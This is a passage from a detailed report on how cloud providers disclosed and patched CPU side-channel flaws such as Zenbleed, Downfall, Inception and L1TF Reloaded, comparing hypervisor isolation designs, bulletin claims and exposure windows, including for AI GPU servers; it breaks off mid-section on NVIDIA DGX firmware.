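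Google's advice divided responsibility correctly between provider and customer, but the wording was easy to overlook. Customers had to understand the phrase and realise that it covered cases such as containers rented out to clients. Google also didn't explain why the host fixes couldn't protect programs inside a VM from one another. AMD prepared separate guidance on the options for public cloud users and listed it in its note about the flaw, alongside the technical update for developers.

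OVHcloud gave much more detailed instructions to customers who rented physical servers. Its *How to mitigate the Inception vulnerability* (2023) lists 26 ranges of bare-metal servers as potentially affected, compared with 15 for Zenbleed. OVHcloud asked customers to run a checking tool that its team maintains, then judge the risk based on who could run code on the server, as they had for Zenbleed.

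OVHcloud's instructions depended on the processor. On Zen 1 and Zen 2, customers needed an updated kernel but no new microcode. They could also turn off SMT, which removes the second thread that the attack needs on those chips, but OVHcloud warned that this might seriously reduce performance. On Zen 3 and Zen 4, customers needed both a new kernel and new microcode. They could get the microcode through their operating system, or they could restart the server from OVHcloud's control panel to get it through the network method planned for Zenbleed, with the same limits.

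The guide first says that Zen 3 and Zen 4 machines need both updates to be "fully protected", but later suggests that the kernel update would be enough without the microcode. The first instruction is safer. The later Linux documentation classes a machine with safe RET but no microcode as vulnerable, because its programs may still be able to attack one another.

OVHcloud again listed its public cloud, private cloud and web hosting as "not impacted" without giving a reason, and this time the reason mattered to customers. If those products ran on affected AMD chips and OVHcloud had fixed the hosts, public cloud customers still had to update their own kernels, and "not impacted" was misleading. If they ran on other processors, the statement was complete. In web hosting, the provider normally runs the operating system too, so both parts of the fix are its job.

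IONOS Cloud's *Advisory on CVE-2023-20569* lists Dedicated Core Servers, vCPU Servers and Cubes as affected and fully patched. It gives no completion date, but as with Downfall, the company's register dates the fix to no earlier than 14 August. The advisory still includes an older passage saying that IONOS was investigating the risk. It warns that an attacker might reach other VMs or the host, which goes further than AMD's account, but it doesn't mention updating the kernel inside a VM.

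| Provider | Date (2023) | Claim about its own systems | Advice to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 8 August | Fixes already on the server fleet | Consider operating-system fixes if a VM runs untrusted code |
| OVHcloud | Undated; guide edited 22 August | Public cloud, private cloud and web hosting "not impacted" | Bare-metal customers: update the kernel, and the microcode on Zen 3 and Zen 4 |
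| IONOS Cloud | Undated; fixed 14 August or later | Three products patched | None |

Customers who rented VMs with affected AMD processors from AWS or Azure had the same work to do, whatever those companies had done to their hosts, because a provider cannot finish this fix when the customer controls the VM's operating system.

### Changes since 2023

AMD later gave hypervisors another way to protect the host, a processor setting called BpSpecReduce, described in its *Technical Update Regarding Speculative Return Stack Overflow* (revised February 2024). On processors that support the setting, Linux uses it instead of the flush on exit from a VM, and Linux developers say it reduces performance much less.

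On some newer processors, programs can't use Inception against their own kernel, so Linux turns safe RET off and the customer no longer has to protect the VM's kernel. The provider still has to protect the host from its VMs. Tom's Hardware's *Zen 5 CPU performance is unaffected by Inception mitigation* described Zen 5, which AMD launched in 2024, as completely immune, but it based this on tests of a desktop chip. A processor that needs no fix in a desktop may still need a setting changed when it runs other people's VMs.

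According to a list of notices from the server maker MiTAC Computing, Google's security researchers reported a new way to exploit Inception on Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors in November 2024, but AMD believed its existing mitigations still worked.

AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability*, published on 6 August 2026, describes how an attacker might weaken safe RET by triggering an interrupt at exactly the right moment. Daniël Trujillo, one of the researchers who found Inception, demonstrated this on Zen 1 and Zen 2 and suspected it could also affect Zen 3 and Zen 4. AMD attributed the problem to the way Linux implements safe RET, and its notice didn't include a new fix.

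A host that relies on flushing at each exit from a VM doesn't use safe RET for that boundary, so the new attack may matter less to providers that chose the flush. Customers running Linux are more likely to be affected, because safe RET is the default inside their VMs. On 24 August 2026, more than two weeks after AMD's notice, Google Cloud's bulletin page had no entry on the problem.

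## Whether hypervisor design protects tenants before the patch

AWS took four days to install its Zenbleed fix, but it wrote in its bulletin that the design of its Nitro hypervisor meant there was "no risk of cross-instance data access" in the meantime. Nitro is the combination of hypervisor software and custom hardware on which AWS runs its VMs. The bulletin didn't explain which part of the design gave this protection. If AWS was right, the delay mattered much less to its customers than it would have on a host that isolated VMs less strictly.

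### Four ways to keep tenants apart

The simplest protection is to give each VM its own cores for as long as it runs. Zenbleed and Downfall both read data left in storage inside one core, so an attacker on a dedicated core can read only its own data and whatever the hypervisor has handled there. The hypervisor's data is an important exception because the hypervisor runs on the VM's core whenever the VM needs something from the host.

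Dedicated cores are expensive, since the provider can't sell a customer's idle core to anyone else. With core scheduling, tenants take turns on a core instead of sharing its threads. This blocks attacks from the neighbouring thread, such as Moghimi's key theft with Downfall, but it doesn't remove data that the previous tenant left behind.

A provider that lets tenants take turns on a core must clear it between them, and has to know what to clear. Moghimi cleared every buffer he could, and Downfall still leaked data. Zenbleed leaks data from the register file, where a Zen 2 core doesn't store zeros. A hypervisor that cleared the registers by writing zeros could therefore leave a tenant's data in the file, so it would need to write enough other values to fill it.

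With Inception, an attacker makes more privileged code load the data. If that code is the hypervisor, it runs on the attacker's core under either scheduling arrangement, so clearing the core when the next tenant arrives is too late. Keeping other tenants' memory out of the hypervisor's address space, the memory its code can reach, does help. Without the full map of physical memory that a standard Linux host has, the hypervisor can't load another tenant's data even by mistake, though an attacker could still read the hypervisor's own data.

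The entries below are inferences from how the flaws work, not test results, and they cover only theft of one tenant's data by another.

| Design | Zenbleed | Downfall | Inception, from a VM against the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cores | Stops it, unless the hypervisor brings other tenants' data onto the core | Same as for Zenbleed | Doesn't stop it |
| Core scheduling | Stops leaks from the other thread only | Stops leaks from the other thread only | Doesn't stop it |
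| Clearing the core between tenants | Works only if it overwrites the register file | The methods Moghimi tried failed | Doesn't stop it |
| Other tenants' memory kept out of the hypervisor | Removes one route onto the attacker's core | Removes one route onto the attacker's core | Protects other tenants' memory, but not the host's own data |

None of these designs separates programs inside the same VM. Wiz concluded that an attacker using Zenbleed on AWS could read data only from their own instance. But it warned that an attacker in one container could read data from others on the same machine, and a customer may run containers for several clients in one VM. For such customers, the wait for AWS's microcode mattered.

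Google made the same distinction for two AMD flaws in July 2025. Google Cloud had already stopped leaks between VMs, but it warned that programs within one VM could still exploit the flaws. To get the extra protection, customers needed a kernel that supported it and had to stop their VMs completely and start them again, because rebooting the operating system wasn't enough.

### What the providers have documented

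AWS gives the fullest account of its policy for EC2, its VM rental service, in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*. On most instance types, AWS assigns whole cores and a fixed amount of memory to an instance for as long as the instance runs on that host. A c5.4xlarge instance, for example, gets eight cores and 32 GiB of memory. Where a core has two threads, AWS sells virtual CPUs in pairs, so even the smallest instance occupies both threads.

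The main exception is the cheaper "burstable" range, such as T3, T3a and T4g, which AWS sells for software that is idle much of the time. Two customers' burstable instances can run on the same core, but never at the same time. AWS says the hypervisor removes all of the previous instance's state at each switch, but doesn't list what the hypervisor clears. Some instances also share the L3 cache, and those of the older A1 type share the L2 cache too.

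These exceptions help explain what AWS wrote in 2023. None of the four instance families that AWS listed for Zenbleed is burstable, so its claim depended on dedicated cores and on how little the hypervisor does on them, rather than on clearing anything between customers. Nitro handles network and storage traffic on separate hardware, so other customers' data doesn't pass through the host processor's buffers on its way to a disk or the network. AWS also keeps customers' memory out of the hypervisor's address space. On paper, this is a convincing case that the design protected customers from Zenbleed.

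The case that hypervisor design protected tenants was weaker for Downfall, because T3 instances run on Intel Xeon chips of the affected generations. On those instances, AWS would have relied on clearing the core, which hadn't worked in Moghimi's tests. In its Downfall statement, AWS didn't repeat the claim that its hypervisor design alone removed the risk.

Google has published less about how it assigns cores. Researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam read its documentation as suggesting that it uses core scheduling, then found signs of this from inside a rented VM. Google also sells small "shared-core" VMs whose virtual CPUs take turns on a core, much like AWS's burstable instances.

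In 2018 Microsoft described HyperClear, a set of changes to Hyper-V, the hypervisor that Azure uses. HyperClear combines a core scheduler with separate address spaces so that the hypervisor can access less customer data. AWS cites it as an example of the extensive changes that other hypervisors needed and Nitro didn't. AWS is not a neutral judge of a competitor, although a later public test covered AWS's design but not Microsoft's.

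### L1TF Reloaded: a test on two commercial clouds

The test used L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a flaw older than the three from 2023. It affects Intel chips made before about 2019 and lets a VM read whatever is in the core's innermost data cache, even if it belongs to the host or another tenant. Microcode can't fix it. The complete software remedy is to turn off the hardware feature that translates VMs' memory addresses, which slows the VMs drastically. Providers instead cleared the cache before a VM resumed and used core scheduling to keep other tenants off the core's other thread.

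AWS's *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018) stated that AWS had built-in protections against attacks like L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) and had added more for L1TF itself. Google's *Product Status* described the infrastructure behind its Cloud Dataflow service as "protected against known attacks".

One gap remained because a customer's VM can still run on one thread of a core while the hypervisor runs on the other. To close it, the hypervisor would have to pause the VM's thread every time, which would slow the system considerably. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, showed that the danger was real, though the Linux kernel's developers had called it "debatable". Their attack, L1TF Reloaded, combined L1TF with a common fragment of hypervisor code that was considered harmless by itself, and made the hypervisor bring data of their choice into the cache.

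The researchers rented Google N1 and AWS C5 machines and used a server of their own. They didn't test Azure. To avoid exposing real customers, they rented whole hosts and attacked only their own VMs, with both companies' permission. AWS and Google confirmed that shared hosts used the same hardware and software as the rented ones. Neither company told the researchers which kernel its hosts ran or which defences it had installed.

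| | Google Cloud (N1) | AWS (C5) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the host's own memory | Yes | Yes |
| Found other VMs on the host | Yes | Yes |
| Listed programs inside a victim's VM | Yes | No |
| Stole a web server's private key | Yes, in 25 of 28 runs | No |
| Accuracy at about one byte per second | About 50% | About 95% |

On Google Cloud the successful runs took 14.2 hours on average, but the time varied widely. Finding a starting point in memory took between half an hour and three days, and the other three runs failed at that stage. The researchers then filled the host with VMs that strained its memory, disks and network. All ten further runs succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average. The attack therefore also works on busy machines, contrary to the usual objection that such attacks work only on quiet laboratory ones.

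Accuracy was low on Google's cloud because of an extra defence, which the company confirmed it had but hadn't made public. This defence only slowed the attack. AWS had no comparable obstacle, and the researchers could read its host kernel more accurately than Google's. They still got no data from inside another VM, because AWS had removed customers' memory from the host's address space. AWS's C5 machines have Intel chips, while its Zenbleed-affected instances had AMD chips, so the experiment didn't test the 2023 claim directly. It did show that the hypervisor design on which the claim depended worked against this attack.

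AWS's protection was incomplete. Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) reported in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* that AWS had removed a victim VM's records from one part of the host's memory map but not from another, where the attack could read them. Host data can also help an attacker exploit another bug. The researchers didn't check whether customer data might also remain in places such as kernel stacks or I/O buffers, and they urged Amazon to publish the details. They concluded that AWS customers' data wasn't at direct risk, but that the system's security was weaker than it should have been.

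Neither company noticed the attack, although the researchers ran versions of it for months and Google had been monitoring for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. A lack of alerts is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used such a flaw.

Core scheduling and dedicated cores helped the attacker, who needs two threads on one core, because both policies guarantee this to a customer with two virtual CPUs. They are still worthwhile, since without them the attacker could read a neighbour's data directly from the cache. But they separate tenants only from one another, not from the hypervisor, which runs on the same core as each tenant.

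That matters for Downfall, which Hertogh and colleagues listed among the flaws that leak data from a core in a similar way. Plain reads don't leak directly through Downfall, so an attacker would have to adapt the method by making the hypervisor handle a neighbour's data with vector or block-copy instructions. Still, dedicated cores didn't necessarily protect an unpatched host from Downfall if its hypervisor could reach every tenant's memory.

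### How the providers responded to L1TF Reloaded

The researchers reported the attack to AWS and Google in May 2025 and made it public in August. Linux adopted their patch, which removed the fragment of code they had used, and both companies installed it. Google Cloud announced on 11 August that it had fixed its server fleet and that customers didn't need to do anything. It said its 2018 measures had dealt with the risks known at the time and that it had been studying the remaining risk since.

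Removing one fragment doesn't remove the others. Google's engineers tried in 2020 to find and fix every such fragment in KVM, but they missed this one. VUSec, the Amsterdam university's systems security group, calls repairs of this kind "spot mitigations" because they stop a known attack and leave its cause in place. Google therefore also deployed address space isolation on its L1TF-vulnerable machines, so that the hypervisor normally runs without access to sensitive data and switches to a fuller view of memory only when it needs to. This is close to the protection AWS already had, though the provider still has to decide correctly which data is sensitive.

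Google accepted that the attack had directly threatened its customers and paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given. For AWS, Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that the attack didn't put the data of customers on Nitro at risk. The experiments support him, though the researchers left some questions open. AWS had sponsored part of the work, as CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* reported, and both companies gave the researchers free use of their clouds. These ties are a reason for some caution about the researchers' praise for the two companies, but less about their results, which both companies reproduced.

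The researchers estimate that four of AWS's ten Intel-based general-purpose instance types and four of Google's 20 Intel-based types could still run on processors vulnerable to L1TF.

One stronger option is to run the hypervisor on separate cores from customers' VMs. This would have stopped L1TF Reloaded and would also prevent a VM from using a core-level flaw to read the host's data. The proposal's developers haven't reported how fast it runs with more than one VM on a host, the case that matters to cloud providers.

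### VMScape: the part of the hypervisor left unprotected

A month after L1TF Reloaded, researchers at ETH Zurich, where the Inception team also worked, published an attack called VMScape. According to their summary, quoted by Openwall (2025), the branch predictor on every generation of AMD's Zen processors can't distinguish the host's predictions from a VM's. Some older Intel chips are vulnerable too.

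Many hypervisors have two parts. On a typical Linux host, KVM runs inside the kernel, while a separate program, QEMU, imitates devices such as disks for the VM. The existing fixes protected KVM, but not QEMU, from a malicious VM's predictions. In tests described in OODA Loop's *VMScape*, researchers leaked 32 bytes per second from the host and recovered a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes.

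The tests used KVM and QEMU on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, not a commercial cloud. According to TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data*, the researchers argued that every provider running that software on vulnerable chips was affected. That is plausible for a provider with a standard setup, but large clouds have often replaced QEMU or moved its work elsewhere. Nitro's separate network and storage hardware, for example, should leave much less of this kind of code on the host for a VM to attack, though the ETH Zurich results don't show whether it does.

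Linux now flushes the branch predictor after a VM exits to the host and before QEMU runs. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300*, the flush adds the most overhead when the host switches to QEMU often. A provider that had responded to Inception by flushing the whole predictor at every VM exit should already have been protected, because that flush would have removed any planted predictions before QEMU ran. A provider using safe RET, the Linux default, would have needed the new fix.

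Google Cloud announced on 11 September 2025 that it had fixed its whole fleet without disrupting customers. Intel said the same day in *VMSCAPE* (2025) that existing defences could stop the attack on its chips and that its engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them. IONOS Cloud's *Advisory on VMScape CPU Vulnerability* repeated Red Hat's "moderate" rating and a score of 6.5 out of 10.

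### Why patch dates don't rank providers by safety

The risk of each unpatched day depends on what the hosts let tenants share. A single unpatched night is serious if a host runs different customers' VMs on the two threads of one core, because Ormandy's published Zenbleed exploit could read their data immediately. If every VM has its own cores and the hypervisor can't reach other customers' memory, even four unpatched days add little risk from other tenants. AWS finished its Zenbleed fixes days after UpCloud and cloudscale.ch, but this doesn't show that its customers were in more danger, because that also depends on how each provider shares its cores.

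A provider with strong isolation can therefore safely patch more slowly, but how much more slowly depends on the flaw. Dedicated cores protect well against Zenbleed and Downfall but not against a VM that uses Inception on its host, so patch dates matter more for Inception unless the provider also keeps tenants' memory out of the hypervisor. A design can also be weaker than its provider believes. Google had relied on its L1TF defences for almost seven years before the Amsterdam researchers got past them, whereas an extra layer that had looked redundant protected AWS's customers.

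Customers have few ways to judge how well a hypervisor protects them. Sovereign Cloud Stack (2023) warned that a standard checking tool run inside a VM can't fully determine this. The Amsterdam researchers had to build their own timing experiments to find out which defences Google and AWS had turned on. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes AWS's later work on mathematical proofs that its isolation code behaves as intended. Such proofs can rule out many programming mistakes, but a processor flaw can break an assumption they depend on.

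Isolation also protects tenants during an embargo, before any fix is public. Customers who don't want to depend on a provider's scheduling can pay AWS for a Dedicated Instance or Dedicated Host, which keeps other customers off the physical server. They still need the patch if they run code they don't trust.

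## What a provider's bulletin proves about its servers

Customers can't inspect the host their VM runs on, so a provider's bulletin is often the only public evidence that it has fixed a flaw. A few bulletins give the time of the last fix to the minute, but most leave it uncertain by days or months, depending on the kind of claim the provider makes.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | What it establishes |
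|---|---|---|
| Fixed before disclosure | Google Cloud on Downfall, 8 August 2023 | No exposure window for the products covered, but not when the work began |
| Fixed by the date of the bulletin | AWS on Zenbleed, 28 July 2023 | The latest possible completion date |
| Fix in progress | Google Cloud on a hypervisor flaw, 6 July 2026 | Some hosts were probably still vulnerable that day |
| Not affected | OVHcloud on its public cloud and Zenbleed | Very little, unless the provider gives a reason |

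Providers often word the first two claims the same way, for example "fixes have already been applied". The difference is whether the provider published the statement on the day of disclosure or later.

A provider may announce that a fix is in progress but never announce that it is finished. In May 2018 Google Cloud added to its bulletin on Spectre and Meltdown that it planned to install Intel's new microcode once Intel had certified it, and promised more detailed timelines on the same page. The bulletin's revision history ends with that entry. Google presumably installed the microcode long ago, but the page doesn't give the date. In August 2025 Google told customers that it would deal with two new Intel flaws during planned maintenance, again without giving a date.

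"Not affected" can mean that the provider has no vulnerable processors, that it has already fixed them, or that its design prevents the harm. In its Downfall statement, AWS gave the last two reasons, crediting both microcode and the design of its infrastructure. The claim may also cover less than customers assume. In 2024 Google wrote that its VM service was not affected by a flaw in xz-utils, a widely used compression package, but warned in the same bulletin that customers who had built their own system images could be at risk.

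Even a truthful "fixed" applies only to the attacks known at the time, as Google's second round of L1TF fixes in 2025 showed.

### Calculating the exposure window

If a provider truthfully announces that it has finished patching its servers, the time from disclosure to that announcement is the longest the exposure window can have been. The time from disclosure to an earlier notice that the work was unfinished is the minimum.

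Ormandy announced Zenbleed at about 14:30 UTC on 24 July 2023. AWS dated its final bulletin 3:30 p.m. Pacific time (22:30 UTC) on 28 July, so its window of exposure after the announcement was at most four days and eight hours. Wiz recorded on 26 July that AWS still intended to install the patch after testing it. If the AWS notice Wiz read was up to date, the window was at least a day and a half.

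The gap for AWS is eight or nine days if counted from when AMD's patches became public, on 20 July or perhaps the 19th. Starting the count that early matters only if somebody worked out the flaw from the patches, which would have been far harder than running the exploit Ormandy published on the 24th.

Google's window of exposure after disclosure may have been zero. It published its bulletin on the day of disclosure, but the surviving text is the revision of 26 July. If Google added the claim that its servers were patched only then, the window could have been almost three days. The start of its rollout is much less certain. AMD dated the finished Rome microcode to 6 June, so Google could have begun at any point in the 48 days before disclosure, or earlier if it deployed the trial version it tested in May.

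| Provider | Evidence of completion | Exposure window for Zenbleed |
|---|---|---|
| cloudscale.ch | Time at which it patched its last host | About 9 hours |
| UpCloud | Statement that it finished by the end of 24 July UTC | At most 9.5 hours |
| Google Cloud | Bulletin of 24 July, revised 26 July | Possibly zero, at most 3 days |
| Linode | Announcement dated 26 July | At most 3 days |
| AWS | Unfinished on 26 July, finished by 28 July | About 1.5 to 4.3 days |
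| Microsoft Azure | None | Unknown |

These maximums partly measure how quickly a company writes its announcements. UpCloud published its post about 25 hours after Ormandy's announcement, and its maximum would have been 25 hours instead of nine and a half if it hadn't said when it finished. AWS may likewise have finished well before the afternoon of the 28th, so Linode and AWS could have finished in the opposite order to their announcements.

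The window is also a worst case, because a provider that patches in batches protects most tenants before it reaches the last host. None of these companies published how many hosts it had fixed by a given hour. cloudscale.ch came closest, publishing its completion time, its method and the order of work. Its lab test is good evidence that the fix worked, but customers still had to rely on the company's records to know that every host had received it.

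### Two Google bulletins from 2026

Google published two bulletins in the summer of 2026 about flaws in KVM, the Linux hypervisor. Customers could easily confuse them, because both flaws are in the same part of KVM and could let a VM break out onto its host.

The first flaw, called Januscape, involves nested virtualization, in which a customer runs a hypervisor inside a VM. KVM keeps "shadow" tables to translate the inner VM's memory addresses into the host's. KVM sometimes reused a page of these tables for the wrong purpose and could then keep using memory it had already freed. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026), written for users of an open-source cloud platform, dates the flaw to 2010. Linux's developers released the fix on 4 July, and the flaw and a working exploit became public on 6 July.

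Google published bulletin GCP-2026-046 the same day, writing that it "is deploying" hot patches to all its VM hosts, so it hadn't finished. Further down, however, it wrote that it had implemented live patching and monitoring "globally". Perhaps the patching system was running everywhere but hadn't yet patched every host. In late August the bulletin still had no update, so customers could not calculate a maximum exposure window.

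The scope was unclear too. Google said the risk applied to VMs on Intel servers that support nested virtualization, whereas Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* lists both Intel and AMD systems as affected. Google didn't explain why it left out AMD, so customers on AMD hosts couldn't tell whether those hosts had ever been at risk.

GCP-2026-052, published on 7 August, is much clearer. Google wrote that it had mitigated "all affected Intel and AMD-based host infrastructure" by live patching, and it named the flaw as CVE-2026-64561. The CVE Program's public record, *CVE-2026-64561* (2026), dates from 4 August, so Google finished within about three days of the record's publication. A public exploit appeared in that time, according to a comment of 6 August on Red Hat's tracking entry, though its author didn't consider it ready for use against a cloud. The bulletin concerns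 a different flaw from Januscape, so it isn't the missing completion notice for Januscape.

Cozystack's advisory on Januscape was blunter than either. It warned that Talos Linux, the operating system on its users' hosts, had no fixed release yet, so users were still exposed and needed to protect themselves immediately.

### Why hypervisor code is easier to patch

The Januscape fix adds one line to one KVM function, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*. KVM now reuses a shadow page only if both its address and its purpose match. The source code is public, so the provider can read the change, then build and test a hot patch itself for each kernel version it runs. If the patch causes problems, the provider can usually switch back to the old function.

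For microcode, the provider depends on the processor's maker, which supplies an opaque file for each chip model. Loading the file on a running host is also riskier, and reverting to the old version normally takes a restart. Providers therefore have more reason to test microcode slowly, so AWS's four days for Zenbleed aren't a good guide to how fast it could repair its hypervisor.

A drawback of hot-patching is that customers can see even less of it than of a microcode update, which at least has a revision number. A patched function in the host's kernel leaves no mark that a VM can read.

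Later in 2026, after Google's two bulletins, Wallen described another escape from a KVM guest to its host in *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability*.

### Why some providers publish nothing

Microsoft's public silence about Zenbleed on Azure was consistent with its policy at the time. Its *Anatomy of a Cloud-Service Security Update* (2022) explains that the company gave a cloud flaw a CVE number when it wanted customers or the industry to act. The CVE programme had allowed numbers for such cases since 2019. Microsoft usually saw no need for a CVE number if it could fix the flaw alone.

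Microsoft's *Understanding Service Health communications for Azure vulnerabilities* (2023), published six weeks before Zenbleed's disclosure, describes how the company notified customers of some vulnerabilities through Azure's customer portal, and only if they had vulnerable resources or needed to act. Microsoft could therefore have notified every Azure customer using a Zen 2 machine without creating a public record. For flaws in another company's product, Microsoft left that company to assign the CVE number and said only that it might send its own message. Because Zenbleed was AMD's flaw and Azure's customers couldn't install the microcode themselves, the policy gave Microsoft little reason to publish anything.

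A provider that publishes nothing under this policy may still have fixed a flaw quickly. heise online's *Microsoft* describes an Azure flaw with the maximum severity score of 10, which researchers at Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative reported to Microsoft in October 2023. Microsoft fixed it in November and created no CVE entry because customers didn't need to act. When the researchers later published the details, outsiders couldn't tell whether the flaw was still open until Microsoft answered heise's question.

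Microsoft changed its policy in June 2024. Its *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges that cloud providers had generally kept quiet about flaws unless customers had to act, and commits the company to issuing a CVE number for every critical cloud flaw. The CVE programme's new rules encouraged this by recommending a number for any flaw that could cause significant harm. Entries for services that only the provider runs carry a tag, so customers can filter them out. GCVE's *CVE-2025-49707* (2025) is a tagged entry for a flaw in Azure's VMs.

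Microsoft's new policy probably wouldn't have produced an Azure bulletin on Zenbleed, because AMD had already assigned the CVE number and rated the flaw medium, not critical. Even for flaws the policy covers, Microsoft promised only to disclose them, not to say when it had patched the last host.

Microsoft does discuss processor flaws publicly when customers may notice the repair. In January 2018, it wrote in *Securing Azure customers from CPU vulnerability* that it had updated most of Azure and that customers had to reboot their VMs to update the rest. In October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft was still working on updates for an AMD flaw in Azure's confidential-computing clusters, which are meant to protect a customer's data even from the host. Microsoft promised to notify customers if they needed to reboot.

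Providers that publish dates are a poor sample of all providers, because some stay silent after fixing everything without disturbing anyone, and others may do so because a date would embarrass them. For Zenbleed, six providers announced that they had finished (Google Cloud, UpCloud, cloudscale.ch, Oderland, Linode and AWS), and six other well-known ones seem to have published nothing. If the silent six all finished on the first night, the typical provider took less than a day. If they were all slower than AWS, the typical provider took more than four days, possibly months. Some of the silent six may have had no Zen 2 hosts and so shouldn't be counted.

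Garloff and Pataky explain that providers on Sovereign Cloud Stack must add the letter "i", for insecure, to a VM type's name unless they commit to the platform's one-month limit for fixes. Customers can therefore check for the commitment before any flaw appears. It is only a promise, though, and a month is a long time to wait for a fix when a working exploit is public.

### What a customer can check from inside a VM

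For Zenbleed, Wiz suggested that customers with Linux VMs check the processor's model name, to see whether it is a Zen 2 chip, and its microcode revision.

The microcode revision a VM sees can come from the hypervisor, so it may not match the hardware. If KVM gives every guest the same revision number, as it did in 2012, a VM can appear unpatched on a patched host. A hypervisor could also show a new number on an unpatched host. Linux normally reads the revision when it starts, so a VM that was running while the provider updated the host may keep showing the old one.

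Security scanners can also mislead customers. Wiz warned that some of them check the microcode package inside the VM and report a vulnerability if it is out of date. This is a false alarm because the package has no effect on the host, and for the same reason an up-to-date package doesn't prove that the VM is safe. A provider can confirm its own rollout with the standard checking tool, but the tool is unreliable inside a VM.

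Running the exploit would be a better test for Zenbleed. A customer could load known values into vector registers with one program and try to read them with another in the same VM. This should reveal missing microcode even on AWS, because dedicated cores don't separate a customer's own programs. But on a host where tenants share cores, the test might expose another customer's data, so the customer would need the provider's permission. Finding no leak would also only show that the exploit failed on that host at that time.

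The Downfall fix might be easier to detect because it slows gather instructions. A customer who regularly times a program that uses them could look for a sudden slowdown in August 2023. That wouldn't be conclusive, since the provider might have moved the VM to a different processor on the same day.

Customers have no safe test for a flaw like Januscape. The exploit that Ubuntu describes crashes the host, along with every other tenant's VM.

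### Tests by outsiders

"L1TF Reloaded", a paper from Amsterdam researchers, gives much stronger evidence than a bulletin, but it tested one old flaw on one machine type each from Google and AWS, in 2025, so it can't show when any provider applied its 2023 fixes. Wiz covered far more customers by counting AWS environments with Zen 2 machines, but it didn't test whether AWS had patched those machines.

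A survey of patch levels would need to combine the two approaches by running a harmless version of the exploit in many rented VMs. If 300 VMs on randomly chosen hosts all passed, the surveyors could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the provider's hosts were unpatched. But the provider chooses where each VM runs, so the sample wouldn't be truly random. Several VMs might share one host, and older machines might hardly appear. Even a perfectly random sample couldn't show that every host was fixed, and the exposure window lasts until they all are.

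## How soon the fixes reached AI servers

Among the providers that published fix dates in 2023, only AWS gave one for named GPU machines. Its bulletin of 28 July covered the G5 and G4ad families, which run on processors that Zenbleed affects. For other AI servers, customers had to find out which processor each one used and then judge whether a provider's general statement covered it. Owners of NVIDIA's DGX A100 AI server seem to have waited until June 2024 for firmware with the Zenbleed fix.

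### The ordinary processors in a GPU server

GPUs do most of the arithmetic when a company trains or runs an AI model, but they can't run an operating system, so every GPU server also has one or more ordinary processors. These processors start the programs, read training data from storage, prepare it and pass it to the GPUs. They also encrypt and decrypt network traffic and handle the passwords and access keys that programs use to reach storage and other services. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, depend on host processors in the same way.

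Zenbleed, Downfall and Inception are flaws in these ordinary processors. They work the same way whatever AI software the server runs, and a GPU doesn't protect against them. Zenbleed and Downfall leak data from the host processor's vector registers.

### Which machines had which flaw

AWS named the Rome processor in its Zenbleed bulletin, and NVIDIA's firmware notes for the DGX A100 refer to a "RomeBIOS". For the other machines, the table lists the processors they are widely understood to have. The 2023 security notices don't confirm these processors, so the flaws listed in those rows are inferred. A customer can check by reading the processor's model name from inside the machine.

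| AI machine | Host processor | Basis | Flaws | Published fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS G5 and G4ad | AMD Rome | AWS bulletin | Zenbleed, Inception | Zenbleed: by 28 July 2023 |
| AWS P4d (A100 GPUs) | Intel Cascade Lake | General knowledge | Downfall | 8 August 2023 statement, no machines named |
| AWS P5 (H100) | AMD Milan (Zen 3) | General knowledge | Inception | None found |
| Azure ND A100 v4 | AMD Rome | General knowledge | Zenbleed, Inception | None found |
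| Azure ND H100 v5 | Intel Sapphire Rapids | General knowledge | None of the three | Not needed |
| Google A2 (A100) and G2 (L4) | Intel Cascade Lake | General knowledge | Downfall | 8 August 2023, for the whole server fleet |
| Google TPU hosts | Not confirmed | None | Unclear | Fleet-wide statements only |
| Oracle BM.GPU4.8 (A100) | AMD Rome | General knowledge | Zenbleed, Inception | None found |
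| NVIDIA DGX A100 | AMD Rome | Firmware notes | Zenbleed, Inception | Zenbleed: firmware file dated 4 June 2024 |
| NVIDIA DGX-2 (V100) | Intel Skylake | General knowledge | Downfall | No firmware entry found |

If these identifications are right, servers with NVIDIA's A100 GPU were more exposed than many of the newer H100 machines. Several A100 servers used AMD's Rome processor, which was vulnerable to both Zenbleed and Inception, while Azure's H100 machines used an Intel processor with none of the three flaws. AWS's P5, which also used the H100, had a Zen 3 processor that still needed the Inception fix.

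Google's statements probably cover its GPU machines. Google Cloud wrote that it had patched its server fleet "including Google Compute Engine", the service it uses to rent out its A2 and G2 GPU machines. The literal wording also covers TPU hosts, but none of the three bulletins mentions GPUs or TPUs.

The most worrying gap concerns Azure's A100 machines. Microsoft seems to have published nothing about Zenbleed on its hosts, and Wiz omitted these machines from its list of three Azure series with Rome processors. A customer who relied on that list could have concluded that the A100 machines were safe.

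The largest GPU machines carried less risk from other customers. AWS sells P4d only in a size that fills a whole server, so customers don't share the host processor. G5 comes in smaller sizes, and several customers can share one host. AWS's claim that its hypervisor kept customers isolated matters most for shared machines like these, because their processors had a flaw and ran for a few days without the microcode fix.

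### NVIDIA's firmware for the DGX machines

NVIDIA sells DGX servers to companies, universities and cloud providers, and the owners install the updates. The DGX firmware notes show how long fixes could take to arrive through BIOS updates, the usual route.

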